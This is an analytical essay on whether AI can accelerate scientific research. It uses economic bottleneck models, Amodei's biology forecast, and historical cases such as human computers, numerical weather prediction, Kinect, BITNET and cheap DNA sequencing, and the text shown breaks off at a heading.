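AI might do better than computers did. Benjamin Jones points out that much of the slow part of the economy consists of services, such as diagnosis and legal work, where AI can do some of the thinking that earlier machines could not.

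### Amodei's forecast for biology

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects far more than a 44% gain. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that powerful AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal pace. That period begins once vast numbers of AI "geniuses" are running in data centres. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he thought this could be as little as one or two years away, though possibly much further, so nobody can check the forecast until the 2030s.

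Amodei's argument begins with a small number of discoveries, roughly one a year, that he thinks drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He believes that a lot more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, often on small budgets, which suggests that skill is scarcer than equipment. Many could also have come sooner: biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. (Some of that time went on experiments to find out what CRISPR did in bacteria, so it wasn't all a shortage of ideas.)

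Amodei argues that most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI could pursue many at once. He doesn't expect a hundredfold gain, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. He is less worried than most people about clinical trials. He attributes much of their length to drugs that barely work, which need huge studies to detect a benefit, and notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

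Jones's model allows a tenfold gain. With θ = −1, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks and be almost infinitely good at them, or take over 80% and make machines about ten times as productive. Amodei assumes something close to full automation. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and runs them by controlling robots or giving instructions to people.

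In Jones's model, AI has taken over a task such as pipetting if a robot does it, but the task is still human, and still slow, if a technician does it on the AI's instructions. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on robots, or on needing fewer experiments, much more than the phrase "country of geniuses" suggests.

They also differ on how discoveries combine. Suppose that half of biology's progress comes from the major discoveries, and that these become ten times as frequent while the other half continues at the same rate. If the two halves add up, biology advances 5.5 times as fast. If they combine as a harmonic mean, it advances 1.8 times as fast. Amodei avoids the problem by arguing that most of the other progress follows from the major discoveries. This is plausible for laboratory biology, where a new tool speeds up thousands of projects, but less so for medicine, where each new treatment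 needs its own trials.

Amodei's best reply to Jones is that a bottleneck which looks fixed this year may ease over ten years, for example if AI helps develop cell cultures that can replace animal experiments. Jones's fixed list of tasks can't account for such changes.

*Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's response to Amodei's essay, describes how much would have to change for AI to speed up biology. Nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide only about once a day. Making the DNA for one human gene costs several hundred dollars, and the price of synthetic DNA stopped falling around 2020 after a 200-fold drop. Biologists usually can't predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it.

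Robots would not remove all of these delays. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who heads the AI research laboratory FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. Finding the cause took six months. To find it, a robot would have needed to detect an oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

But McCarty thinks scientists can speed up many of the slow steps. *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes, while a bacterium from a salt marsh in Georgia divides every 9.4 minutes, so switching species could shorten some experiments by a day or two. Tenfold progress in biology seems possible if improvements like this arrive alongside better AI, but better reasoning alone probably wouldn't be enough.

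### Better experiments instead of faster ones

AI can also speed up research by reducing the number of slow tests a project needs, as it may have done in Peltz's search for a liver drug. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl split research into four stages (finding a question, forming an idea, designing something to test, and testing it) and multiply the productivity of the four stages. Suppose one in 20 candidate molecules works and a scientist can test one a week. If AI raises the odds to one in two, the average search falls from 20 weeks to two, even though each test still takes a week.

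In this example, better design makes the search ten times faster, which Jones's model with θ = −1 would not allow if testing took up much of the time. Jones treats testing as a fixed part of the work, while in the four-stage model good design reduces the amount of testing. The four-stage model is closer to how chemists screen molecules, and Jones's is closer to a clinical trial, which a company has to run even if it is certain the drug works. Better design can't shorten the search any further once every candidate works.

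Agrawal and colleagues expect gains to be uneven across fields because AI is best at design when it has plenty of data and a clear measure of success. Materials science has both. Google DeepMind's GNoME assessed more than two million possible crystals and picked out 380,000 that should be stable. But someone still has to make them, and the predictions can mislead. A team from Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million simulations to look for materials that could capture carbon dioxide from the air, but critics said the proposed materials had trouble binding it. One critic wished that "they had computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A team member answered that the aim was to try out better techniques, not to settle on new materials.

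In machine-learning research, testing an idea means running code, so a group can do thousands of experiments a day and AI can help at nearly every stage. Medicine has plenty of data for designing treatments, but clinical trials are slow. In theoretical physics, checking a derivation is quick, but there is little data for training AI to propose new laws of nature.

The chapter is less convincing about what AI can't do. Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgement will remain indispensable for about ten years, especially for guessing at explanations when data are scarce. They illustrate this with the ARC puzzles, in which a person works out a rule from two or three examples. But they also report that AI scores on a version released in 2025 rose from low single digits to 54% by January 2026, close to the 60% that a person typically scores. The Navier–Stokes proof is further evidence against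 assuming that AI can't come up with ideas in mathematics.

If AI learns to choose questions and form ideas well, theoretical physics would gain more than the chapter suggests, while medicine would gain less because a lack of ideas isn't the only thing that slows it down.

### Reorganising the laboratory

Blekhman lists delays in biomedical research that AI barely shortens. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Recruiting patients can take years, and so can breeding and ageing mice. Ethics reviews, biosafety reviews and data-sharing agreements each add months.

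If a project lasts four years from grant application to published paper, and reading and forming hypotheses take up 5% of that time, speeding up those steps with AI can save at most about ten weeks. A funder that decided in four weeks instead of 15 months would save about 14 months.

Blekhman's main example is Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. The others include fast chemical synthesis, quality control, and tests on cells and mice. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance, and kept veterinarians on standby. It is now hiring engineers to add robots.

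Blekhman concludes that the speed came from the laboratory, not the AI. That is mostly right, but the two probably depend on each other. Few companies would pay veterinarians to stand by if chemists needed months to design each molecule. A laboratory that can test a new design every day becomes worth building when AI can supply one every day. The 24-hour figure comes from the company and covers only early data from cells and mice. Human trials would still take years.

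Capable could make these changes because it controls its own laboratory and budget. A university scientist can't shorten a funder's grant cycle or an ethics committee's queue. Blekhman therefore expects that the gains from AI will eventually be large but will depend on universities, funders and journals changing how they work, just as businesses had to reorganise before computers made them much more productive.

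## What did electronic computers do to the sciences that adopted them?

Calculation has been getting cheaper for longer than any other research step that machines have taken over. In the 1940s, electronic computers began to replace people who calculated with pencils and desk calculators, so the effects on jobs and fields have had about eighty years to appear. These workers lost their occupation within a generation, while the sciences that needed their results went on to calculate far more.

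### The people called computers

Until the middle of the 20th century, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. The largest American group worked for the Mathematical Tables Project in New York, which produced tables that scientists used in their own calculations. It had nearly 450 human computers at its peak, according to Rankin's *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project*. A Christian Science Monitor review of David Alan Grier's *When Computers Were Human* gives a figure of more than 300 for 1940, half of them using paper and pencil. These numbers probably overstate scientists' demand for human computers, because the Works Progress Administration, a Depression-era agency set up to give unemployed people jobs, funded the project.

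Langley, a government aeronautics laboratory in Virginia, is a better guide to demand. Its engineers did their own calculations until 1935, when the laboratory set up a pool of five women, known as computers, to do them (McLennan and Gainer, 2012, *When the Computer Wore a Skirt*). According to a 1942 Langley document, the computers did more in a morning than an engineer alone could finish in a day. A junior computer earned $1,440 a year, while men with similar qualifications often started as junior engineers on $2,600. Before Langley had any electronic machines, handing a calculation from a junior engineer to a junior computer cut its labour cost by at least 72% on these figures, though much of that saving came from paying women less.

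Langley had 75 human computers in 1942 and had trained about 400 by 1946. Greater demand for calculation as it became cheaper can explain only part of this hiring, because the country was at war and the laboratory's whole staff grew from 940 to 3,220 between 1941 and 1945.

Langley acquired its first electronic computer in 1947, and IBM began selling its Model 701 in 1952. By the 1960s machines did nearly all the calculating. The Mathematical Association of America's review of Grier's book describes the closing of the large computing offices as the end of a whole segment of the scientific community. Scientists wanted far more calculation at the lower price, but this didn't save the jobs of human computers, because the machines did the arithmetic.

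Electronic computers needed programmers, and some of the human computers took those jobs. At Langley, Sara Bullock headed the group that programmed the 1947 machine. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, most of the male engineers distrusted the new IBM computers and dismissed programming as women's work, so the human computers became the laboratory's first programmers, according to Holland at History.com. Six women programmed the Army's ENIAC, the first fully electronic digital computer in the United States. Some of them had already worked for the military as human computers, according to the National Women's History Museum's *Women and Computing*. The Mathematical Tables Project became the basis of an Institute for Numerical Analysis at the University of California, Los Angeles, according to an abstract from the University of Pennsylvania.

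The change was slow enough for people to adjust. Christine Darden joined Langley as a human computer in 1967, twenty years after the first computing machine arrived. After five years without promotion, she moved into research on sonic booms, and she later earned a doctorate in engineering.

These histories name individuals but don't give the proportion who stayed in science, and historians are more likely to write about people who stayed than about those who left. Most of Langley's human computers had degrees, and Darden had studied programming at college. Most workers in the big computing offices had only finished high school, so they probably had a harder time finding another research job.

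### Weather forecasting

Meteorologists had a use for far more calculation than people could do by hand. In the early 20th century, forecasters plotted observations on a map and predicted the next day's weather from experience, rules of thumb and similar old maps. Physicists already knew the equations governing the atmosphere, but nobody could solve them for real weather.

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate a forecast anyway. He tabulated pressure, wind and other quantities at points on a grid, then used the equations to calculate their values a short time later (Lynch 2007, *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*). Repeating the calculation would extend the forecast further ahead.

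He calculated one six-hour forecast for central Europe by hand, using 23 forms. It predicted that surface pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals, about a seventh of normal atmospheric pressure, but the actual pressure hardly changed.

Richardson's forecast failed because the winds and pressures in its starting data were out of balance, which set off large waves in the calculation. Faster arithmetic would not have corrected this. When Lynch ran a close copy of Richardson's method on a modern computer with the same data, the predicted rise was again 145 hectopascals. When Lynch corrected the data with a filter, the predicted change fell to less than 1 hectopascal.

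Meteorologists therefore needed better theory as well as computers. The mathematician John von Neumann was building a computer in Princeton and chose weather as an ideal problem for it. He persuaded the US Navy to fund a meteorology project, which began in 1946. The project's leader, Jule Charney, simplified the equations so that they no longer produced the fast waves. This also allowed longer time steps, which reduced the amount of calculation.

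In 1950 the team borrowed ENIAC and worked for 33 days and nights, according to *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025). They produced four 24-hour forecasts that matched the large-scale weather pattern reasonably well. Each took about 24 hours to compute, so it was finished at about the end of the period it covered.

A forecast is useful only if it is finished before the weather it predicts, so even a modest further gain in speed could turn the demonstration into a forecasting service. By 1954, models and computers had improved enough to make routine forecasting realistic, according to NOAA's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*, and the United States set up a Joint Numerical Weather Prediction Unit.

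Since then, Lynch estimates, the useful range of forecasts has grown by about one day per decade. If forecasters' computing power doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law, each extra day took about 32 times as much. Weather balloons, satellites and better numerical methods also improved the forecasts. The gains have been slow partly because small errors in the starting data grow as a forecast runs, so each additional day is harder to predict than the last.

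Cheaper computing also let scientists simulate the Earth's climate, which they can't run experiments on. Models of the atmosphere and oceans can simulate centuries of climate, and researchers now test them against the climates of past millennia. Nobody did climate modelling on this scale by hand, so comparing its cost before and after computers would make little sense.

### Particle physics

In the 1950s and 1960s, detectors produced photographs of particle tracks, and laboratories employed people called scanners, many of them women, to search the pictures and measure the interesting ones. Electronic detectors and computers now do this work for far more collisions than any staff could examine.

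The scanners' job disappeared, as the human computers' had, but particle physics still needed many people. The economist Bronwyn Hall (2025) discusses the field in a comment on Jones's model of bottlenecks in research. According to Jones's summary, computing radically improved some key tasks, but people still do a large share of the important work, perhaps partly because new tools created new tasks for them.

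A 2015 paper from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, listed more than 5,000 authors. It combined two teams' measurements of the mass of the Higgs boson. Computing is only one reason for teams of this size, since the experiments also needed enormous detectors and an accelerator 27 kilometres round. But such detectors would have been of little use if nobody could process the data. Cheap computing probably replaced the scanners but increased the demand for physicists and engineers.

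### Economics

Economists use regression to estimate how one quantity, such as a person's wage, varies with others, such as schooling and age. The slowest part of the arithmetic is inverting a matrix. Jones writes that inverting one for a large modern dataset would take him a lifetime by hand, but his computer does it in a minute. If a lifetime means 80,000 working hours, the computer is almost five million times faster. Economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much, which Jones takes as evidence of strong bottlenecks.

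The comparison exaggerates how much time economists saved, because none of them had been spending a lifetime on one matrix. They ran small regressions, paid assistants to do the arithmetic or worked on theory instead. By Amdahl's law, making regression instant could save only the share of a project's time that regression had taken. Most of the benefit had to come from studies that nobody would have attempted before, and Jones has no measure of what those added.

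We know more about what economists chose to do. Daniel Hamermesh (2013), in *Six Decades of Top Economics Publishing*, classified the articles in three leading journals. Pure theory made up more than half of them in 1983 and about a fifth in 2011. Papers using data that their authors had put together themselves increased the most, while papers using ready-made public datasets became somewhat less common. We would expect this if good data had replaced calculation as the scarce input.

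Cheaper regression can't fully explain the later change, because computing costs had also fallen steeply in the two decades before 1983, yet theory's share of the journals did not fall in that period. Personal computers, easier software and new methods for working out cause and effect probably all contributed.

### A games console accessory that automated motion sensing

Computers spread through science over decades, alongside many other changes, so their effect is hard to isolate. But in November 2010, one research tool suddenly became much cheaper when Microsoft released Kinect, a $150 accessory that let people control its Xbox games console by moving their bodies. Within a week, a Spanish student had written software that connected it to ordinary computers. Researchers could now record movement in three dimensions for about 1% of the price of the specialist cameras they had been using,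 which sold for $10,000 to $20,000. Kinect also did much of the image processing that motion-sensing specialists had written their own code to do.

Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, used this surprise to run a difference-in-differences study of computer scientists and electrical engineers, comparing the four years before the launch with the four years after. They studied insiders, who had published on motion sensing before Kinect, and outsiders, who began only afterwards. They matched both groups with other researchers who had similar publication records, numbers of co-authors and ranges of topics.

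| Change relative to matched researchers | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | up 9% | up 65% |
| Papers per year, weighted by citations | up 9% | up 71% |
| Range of topics covered each year | up 8% | up 65% |

Many of the new projects applied motion sensing to other problems. One outsider who had worked on sound waves began to study seizures in infants, using video as well as audio. An insider adapted computer vision to diagnose malaria and identify tumours. Another researcher told Furman and Teodoridis that the field had moved from how to capture shape and motion to what to do with the information.

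Newcomers also entered motion-sensing research. The number of authors who published a motion-sensing paper in their first year in the publication database nearly doubled, from 1,502 in 2010 to 2,985 in 2014, while the number of all other new authors fell by about a fifth. An earlier study by Teodoridis found that research teams began to include specialists from outside motion sensing.

The estimate of a 65% gain in outsiders' papers is probably too high. Furman and Teodoridis counted people as outsiders only if they took up motion sensing after Kinect's launch. People who write more papers are more likely to write one about motion sensing, so this method tends to select people who were becoming more productive anyway. The outsiders also published 36% more papers on other subjects. Furman and Teodoridis interpret this as a benefit that spread to the rest of the outsiders' work, but the same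 increase would appear if the people who tried Kinect were already becoming more productive.

The 9% figure for insiders is more reliable, because the study classified them by their papers from before the launch. But the main analysis includes only people who published both before and after Kinect arrived, so it would miss a specialist who left research because the device had made their coding skills redundant. The study is therefore good evidence that the specialists who stayed did well, but it can't rule out that Kinect drove others out of research.

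### An early network between universities

BITNET, an early relative of the internet, made it easier to work with people elsewhere. From 1981 it let academics at connected universities exchange email and data files. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) studied 270 American universities that published in seven leading electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. Sixty-six universities had connected by 1984 and 225 by 1990, so they could compare pairs of universities that were both connected with pairs in which at least one was not.

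Connecting both universities to the network raised their chance of publishing together in a given year by about 40%. Connecting only one had no detectable effect. This fits with email causing the increase, since both universities needed access to use it with each other. Collaboration also didn't start to rise before the connection, as it might have if ambitious universities had been expanding their research and joining the network at the same time.

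Middle-ranking universities gained most. Their collaboration with top universities rose by 133%, and they were the only group to publish more papers overall after joining the network. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network allowed a division of labour. For example, researchers at a top university with grants and expensive equipment could now send data to colleagues elsewhere for analysis.

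The effect was strongest for top and middle-ranking universities that were close together, such as MIT and Northeastern University in the Boston area, even though email saves more on communication with distant colleagues. Researchers still seem to have needed to meet, and email made each meeting more useful.

This study can't show whether engineers as a whole became more productive, because the seven journals had limited space and an extra paper from a middle-ranking university could displace someone else's. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022) avoid this problem in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* by counting patents, which have no such limit. They found that inventors connected to universities patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, mostly in teams that had not worked together before.

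Easier communication doesn't necessarily broaden research, however. *Communication costs in science* (2024) finds that after an institution connected to NSFNET, a later network, citations per paper rose by more than 10%, but researchers cited their own field more and other disciplines less. Kinect gave researchers a tool they could take into new subjects, whereas a network could also help them find more people who shared their existing interests.

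### Did cheaper computing make these fields grow?

Computers clearly changed the direction of research. Meteorologists began to simulate the climate, economists turned from theory to data, and engineers applied motion sensing to medicine. The evidence that computers changed the pace of research is weaker. Weather forecasting has the best measure of real progress, and it improved steadily while computing power grew exponentially. In the Kinect study, even the citation-weighted figures measure papers and the attention they received, which may not reflect real advances.

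The number of researchers depends on whom we count. Human computers and track scanners lost their occupations, while programmers, climate modellers and large teams of physicists appeared. The new jobs often required more education than the old ones, so a field can grow while many of its former workers are no longer qualified to work in it.

It is much harder to show that computers caused the growth, because American defence agencies were spending heavily on research and universities were expanding in the same decades. Langley hired human computers because the country needed aircraft, and it would have needed more staff whatever a calculation cost. Funding could also explain the BITNET results, since the ten largest research universities' share of federal research money fell from 37% in 1958 to 20% by 1990, and most of the difference went to middle-ranking universities. Agrawal and Goldfarb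 reply that collaboration rose just after each university connected, which a slow shift in funding wouldn't explain. That is convincing for the rise in collaboration, but less so for the longer-term rise of the middle-ranking universities.

Military funding complicates matters further because it helped make computing cheap. The Army paid for ENIAC, and the Navy backed the meteorology project four years before the first computer forecast. In weather forecasting, at least, the funder wanted results enough to pay for the work that would make them affordable, rather than waiting for the price to fall before buying more. Meteorology might have grown much less if computers had become equally cheap but demand for better forecasts had been weaker.

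Kinect is the cleanest test because Microsoft designed it for games, so demand from scientists didn't affect its low price or timing. Within four years, output rose, newcomers entered the field and researchers changed topics. But the field was one small area of engineering, and specialists still had plenty to do because Kinect automated only part of their work.

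## What happened to biology when DNA sequencing became cheap?

DNA sequencing means reading the order of DNA's four chemical bases, A, C, G and T. Sequencing one copy of the human genome, which is about 3 billion bases long, cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. The cost of computing fell far less over the same years.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) recorded DNA sequencing costs at the laboratories it funded, so the fall in those costs is much easier to measure than the spread of computers.

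### The price of a genome

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the first human genome, finished in 2003. The often-quoted cost of $2.7 billion is the whole US contribution, which also paid for new technology, chromosome maps, other species' genomes and ethics research. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that sequencing the first human genome cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Sequencing a second one in 2003 would have cost about $50 million.

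In *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand compare NHGRI's figures for the cost of sequencing a genome with what it would have been under Moore's law, halving every two years.

| Date | Cost per human genome | Cost under Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 | $95,263,072 |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 | $11,907,884 |
| October 2011 | $7,743 | $2,976,971 |
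| October 2015 | $1,245 | $744,243 |
| May 2022 | $525 | $78,229 |

Over the whole period, the cost of sequencing fell about 180,000-fold. It would have fallen 1,200-fold if it had followed Moore's law. Most of the drop came in the four years from October 2007, when the cost fell more than 900-fold. After October 2015 it fell only 2.4-fold in almost seven years, slower than Moore's law.

These figures cover staff, chemicals, machines, overheads and the first processing of the data. They leave out quality control, the development of new methods and nearly all the analysis. They are also partly hypothetical. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the laboratories spent much of the period sequencing other organisms, such as chickens, honeybees and microbes, and that NHGRI calculated the cost of a human genome from the cost per million bases.

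NHGRI's series stops in 2022, but companies have since advertised lower prices. Illumina, the leading maker of sequencing machines, claimed $200 per genome in 2024, according to Front Line Genomics. In October 2026, Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a "$60 genome". Companies count different costs, so these prices don't reliably extend the series.

### Why sequencing became cheaper

The machines of the Human Genome Project read DNA in fragments of 500 to 600 bases, each in its own thin tube. Around 2008 the large laboratories switched to machines that read hundreds of millions of much shorter fragments at once. In the most common design, the fragments are fixed to glass. The machine builds a matching strand on each fragment, one base at a time, and photographs a coloured label that identifies each added base. Each round of chemistry therefore reads one more base of every fragment.

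Short fragments are harder to put in order, so laboratories now read each position about 30 times on average, up from six. Because each genome requires more reading, its cost has fallen less than the cost of reading a single base, which fell about 880,000-fold.

The first human genome also made later ones cheaper to sequence. A computer could match each new fragment to its place in the finished sequence, which is much easier than assembling a genome from scratch.

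Muir, Li and colleagues (2016) point out in *The real cost of sequencing* that the new machines cost more to buy but much less to run per sample. A laboratory that owns one has a strong reason to keep using it, because each extra sample spreads the purchase price over more samples. The new technology therefore favoured large projects as well as cheap ones.

### The growth of bioinformatics

Bioinformatics is the use of computers to store, compare and interpret biological data. Biologists set up shared databases of DNA sequences in the 1980s, when most biologists could still copy the data they needed onto their own computers. By 2016, one public archive opened in 2007 held almost four petabases (4 × 10¹⁵ bases), according to Muir and colleagues, equivalent to about 44,000 human genomes read 30 times each. *Bioinformatics in Africa* reports that the *Genomes OnLine Database* listed sequencing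 data from 59,909 organisms in June 2015.

Biologists needed new software to use this much data. The early programs for matching two sequences compared every base in one with every base in the other. Placing a single 100-base fragment in the human genome this way takes 300 billion comparisons, and a sequencing run produces hundreds of millions of fragments. Later programs build an index of the genome first and look up each fragment in it. Muir and colleagues found that the running time of matching programs had fallen roughly in line with Moore's law over 40 years, but the price of sequencing fell far faster between 2007 and 2011.

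Governments and universities also paid to build a bioinformatics workforce. Singapore's economic development agency funded a bioinformatics centre in 1996, a state research agency added significant funding from 2000, and two universities started degree programmes in 2002 and 2003 (*Brief Overview of Bioinformatics Activities in Singapore*). South African bioinformatics began with a single university group. After the government funded a national network, the country gained trained postgraduates, new jobs and start-up companies, according to *The Development of Computational Biology in South Africa*.

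The published counts are mostly of papers, and they don't measure how many jobs there were. *Bioinformatics in China* shows that bioinformatics made up a rapidly growing share of China's biomedical papers in the decade to 2008, and that from 2003 this share was higher than the worldwide one. Greece and Cyprus produced 400 bioinformatics papers from 63 institutions within a generation, according to a report on *The Seventh Conference of the Hellenic Society for Computational Biology and Bioinformatics*. These histories come from people in the field, who have some reason to present it as a success.

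Singapore had its centre and its degree programmes well before sequencing prices collapsed in 2008. The Human Genome Project, and the expectation of much more data, probably did more to start the field than cheap sequencing did, though cheap sequencing then gave it far more work.

### From reading DNA to interpreting it

At 2011 prices, sequencing one human genome cost about $6,500. Storing the data and listing the places where the genome differed from the standard one cost less than $200 in computing. Working out what those differences meant could take a team of specialists months and cost more than $100,000. On those figures, free sequencing would have cut the total cost by about 6%.

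Costs break down very differently in hospital laboratories. In a British laboratory that tests patients for cancer and rare diseases, the materials used up in sequencing accounted for 68% to 72% of the total cost, which included analysis and reporting (*The complete costs of genome sequencing*). *Estimating the costs of genomic sequencing in cancer control*, an Australian study, puts preparation and sequencing at 77% on average, data analysis at 9% and storage at 3%. In France, sequencing accounted for 88% of the cost of a test that reads only the protein-coding parts of the genome (*Cost of exome analysis in patients with intellectual disability*).

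The two sets of figures describe different work. A hospital mostly checks a patient's DNA against differences that researchers have already linked to disease, while a research team may be trying to establish such a link for the first time. Interpreting a difference for the first time is expensive, but hospitals can then reuse the result cheaply. So the bottleneck moved from reading DNA to interpreting it mainly in discovery research. For a British family with a rare disease, testing three people's samples cost £7,050, and cheaper sequencing could still cut that price by more than half.

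Muir and colleagues note that most published breakdowns of sequencing costs leave out bioinformatics or count only basic processing. A funder that relied on them would budget too little for analysis.

Combining data may now be the slow step in studies of common diseases. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand expect sequencing to become a routine part of patients' records. Researchers could then study millions of people, but they would need to link the records and make sure each patient's consent covers the study, and cheaper sequencing machines won't help with either.

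### New questions

Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, who worked on NHGRI's sequencing programmes, describe which projects became possible as the price of sequencing fell. In 2002 geneticists wanted to catalogue common genetic differences between people. Sequencing the whole genomes of the roughly 250 people they needed might have cost $2.5 billion, so they sequenced selected parts of the genome and then tested more people for the differences they had found. By 2008, when a genome cost a few hundred thousand dollars, another team could plan to sequence 1,000 people, though still with shortcuts.

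Cancer researchers compared DNA from tumours and healthy tissue in the same patients, and identified nearly 300 genes that drive cancers. From 2010, geneticists could find the cause of some inherited diseases by sequencing a handful of patients and relatives. Two American programmes on common diseases now aim to sequence 300,000 whole genomes between them, which would have cost about $29 trillion at 2001 prices.

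Cheap sequencing let biologists study the whole genome in far more people, but few of the questions they asked were entirely new. Population geneticists had long studied human variation with cruder markers, and cancer researchers already knew that damaged DNA could cause tumours.

Biologists also no longer had to be experts in sequencing to ask questions that depended on it. In the early 2000s the National Human Genome Research Institute began to fund general sequencing capacity at large centres and invited outside scientists to propose what to sequence. Muir and colleagues found that the technology later spread to specialist subjects such as molecular ecology, as we would expect if other fields had a backlog of uses for it.

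But cheap data can draw attention away from whatever it measures badly. Some people have large stretches of DNA that are missing, repeated or rearranged. Scientists could detect many of these changes by 2004, but the cost was prohibitive. The cheaper machines that followed read fragments too short to show the larger changes reliably, so for a time these changes became technically harder to study as sequencing became cheaper. Newer machines read much longer fragments, but Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand put the cost of a high-quality genome from these machines at about $20,000.

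### Familiar genes

The Human Genome Project gave biologists a nearly complete list of human genes, roughly 20,000 of which carry instructions for making proteins. Even so, biologists mostly did not spread their research across the genes on the list.

Edwards and colleagues (2011), in *Too many roads not taken*, counted papers on three families of proteins that matter for drug development. They estimated that more than three-quarters of protein research still focused on the 10% of proteins known before the genome was mapped, although genetic studies had linked many of the others to disease. In one family, researchers favoured proteins that had a good chemical probe, a molecule that switches the protein on or off in an experiment.

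In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict how many papers had been published on each human gene. The model used about 430 features of the genes and their proteins, such as size and how active the gene is in cells. A small number of these features predicted the number of papers fairly well, and many of them had made a gene easier to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s. Early-career scientists who worked on the least-studied genes were also about half as likely to go on to lead a laboratory.

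Neither study can show what would have happened if sequencing had stayed expensive, and some genes are more important than others. But the pattern makes sense given everything a biologist needs to study a gene. Cheap sequencing makes it easier to find a gene and see how it varies between people. It doesn't supply the antibodies, chemical probes and specially bred mice needed to find out what the gene does, and it doesn't make hiring committees value work on that gene.

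Tranchero studied a case in which genetic data did redirect research. A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of people with and without a disease, at hundreds of thousands of positions or more, to find differences that are more common among the patients. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand report that geneticists can now test a sample at nearly two million positions for about $50, and that these studies have linked more than 70,000 differences to diseases and other traits.

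Each link suggests a gene that a drug might act on, so Tranchero could test how companies responded to predictions based on data rather than on a theory of the disease. The studies led companies to invest more, but about a third of that investment went to false positives, or links that turned out to be wrong, so they spent about $1.50 for every dollar that reached a genuine lead.

Companies without expertise in the disease reacted most strongly and were the most likely to pursue false leads. Those with expertise made fewer but better investments. Cheap genetic data therefore worked best alongside specialist knowledge, even though it let companies without that knowledge join the search.

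An earlier abstract by Tranchero helps reconcile these results with the research on familiar genes. Searches that started from data were much more likely to bring in overlooked genes, and were especially useful in areas where scientists knew little. But the resulting discoveries tended to strengthen existing lines of research instead of opening new ones, so genetic data seems to have expanded the range of genes scientists studied more than the range of questions they asked.

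### Eroom's law

Most of the money for the Human Genome Project came from people who hoped for better medicine. One measure of better medicine, the number of new drugs per dollar spent on drug research, fell for decades.

Scannell and colleagues (2012) calculated in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly 80-fold fall. They called this trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards.

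Over the same decades, many steps of drug research became much faster or cheaper. Scannell and colleagues noted that DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, that chemists could make about 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year as before, and that testing a collection of molecules against a protein cost about a tenth of what it had in the mid-1990s. Long before AlphaFold, working out a protein's structure took about a thousandth of the labour it had in the 1960s.

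They proposed four main causes:

- New drugs have to improve on the old ones, which remain on sale as cheap generics. A decent new ulcer drug has little value if an excellent one already costs pennies.
- Regulators ask for more evidence after each safety scandal and rarely relax the rules later.
- Companies got used to adding staff and money whenever they wanted more drugs.
- Companies overestimated how well they could find drugs by testing huge numbers of molecules against a single protein. A molecule can act perfectly on that protein and still do nothing for a patient, because the protein wasn't causing the disease.

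Of these four explanations, only the last describes a problem that better biology could solve, and it is the most relevant to AI. A company that can cheaply test a million molecules against the wrong protein will reach an expensive failure in clinical trials sooner. But this explanation is hard to test separately from the other three because all four developed over the same decades. Counting approvals also treats a drug that helps a few hundred people as equal to one that helps millions.

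The decline began before anyone could sequence DNA, so cheap sequencing can't have caused it. But the trend shows that enormous savings in the early steps did not outweigh whatever was making drugs more expensive overall.

The decline has since stopped. Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Eroom's Law*, found that new drugs per dollar had levelled off around 2010 and then begun to rise. They attributed this partly to better information about which proteins to target, including evidence from human genetics. Companies had also moved towards cancers and rare diseases, where trials can often be smaller. The US Food and Drug Administration's main drug centre approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024, although research spending also rose.

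Sequencing probably contributed little to the start of the recovery. A drug often takes more than ten years to go from an idea to approval, so work on most of the drugs approved in the early 2010s began before sequencing became cheap. Sequencing more plausibly contributed to what came later, because drugs are two to three times as likely to succeed in clinical development when human genetic evidence links the protein they target to the disease. At double the usual success rate, a company needs to test half as many candidates for each new drug.

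The benefit depends on the disease. *Therapeutic Translation of Genomic Science* measures a disease's complexity by how its genetic mutations connect it to other diseases. For less complex diseases, more accumulated knowledge from association studies correlated with much more early-stage drug development, but the link weakened as complexity increased. This correlation may not be causal, since companies may favour simpler diseases for other reasons, but it fits what geneticists found. Dozens or hundreds of genes can contribute to a common disease, each with a small effect, and most of the relevant differences lie outside the parts of DNA that code for proteins. Such findings are much less useful to a drug company than a single faulty gene.

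### The four outcomes

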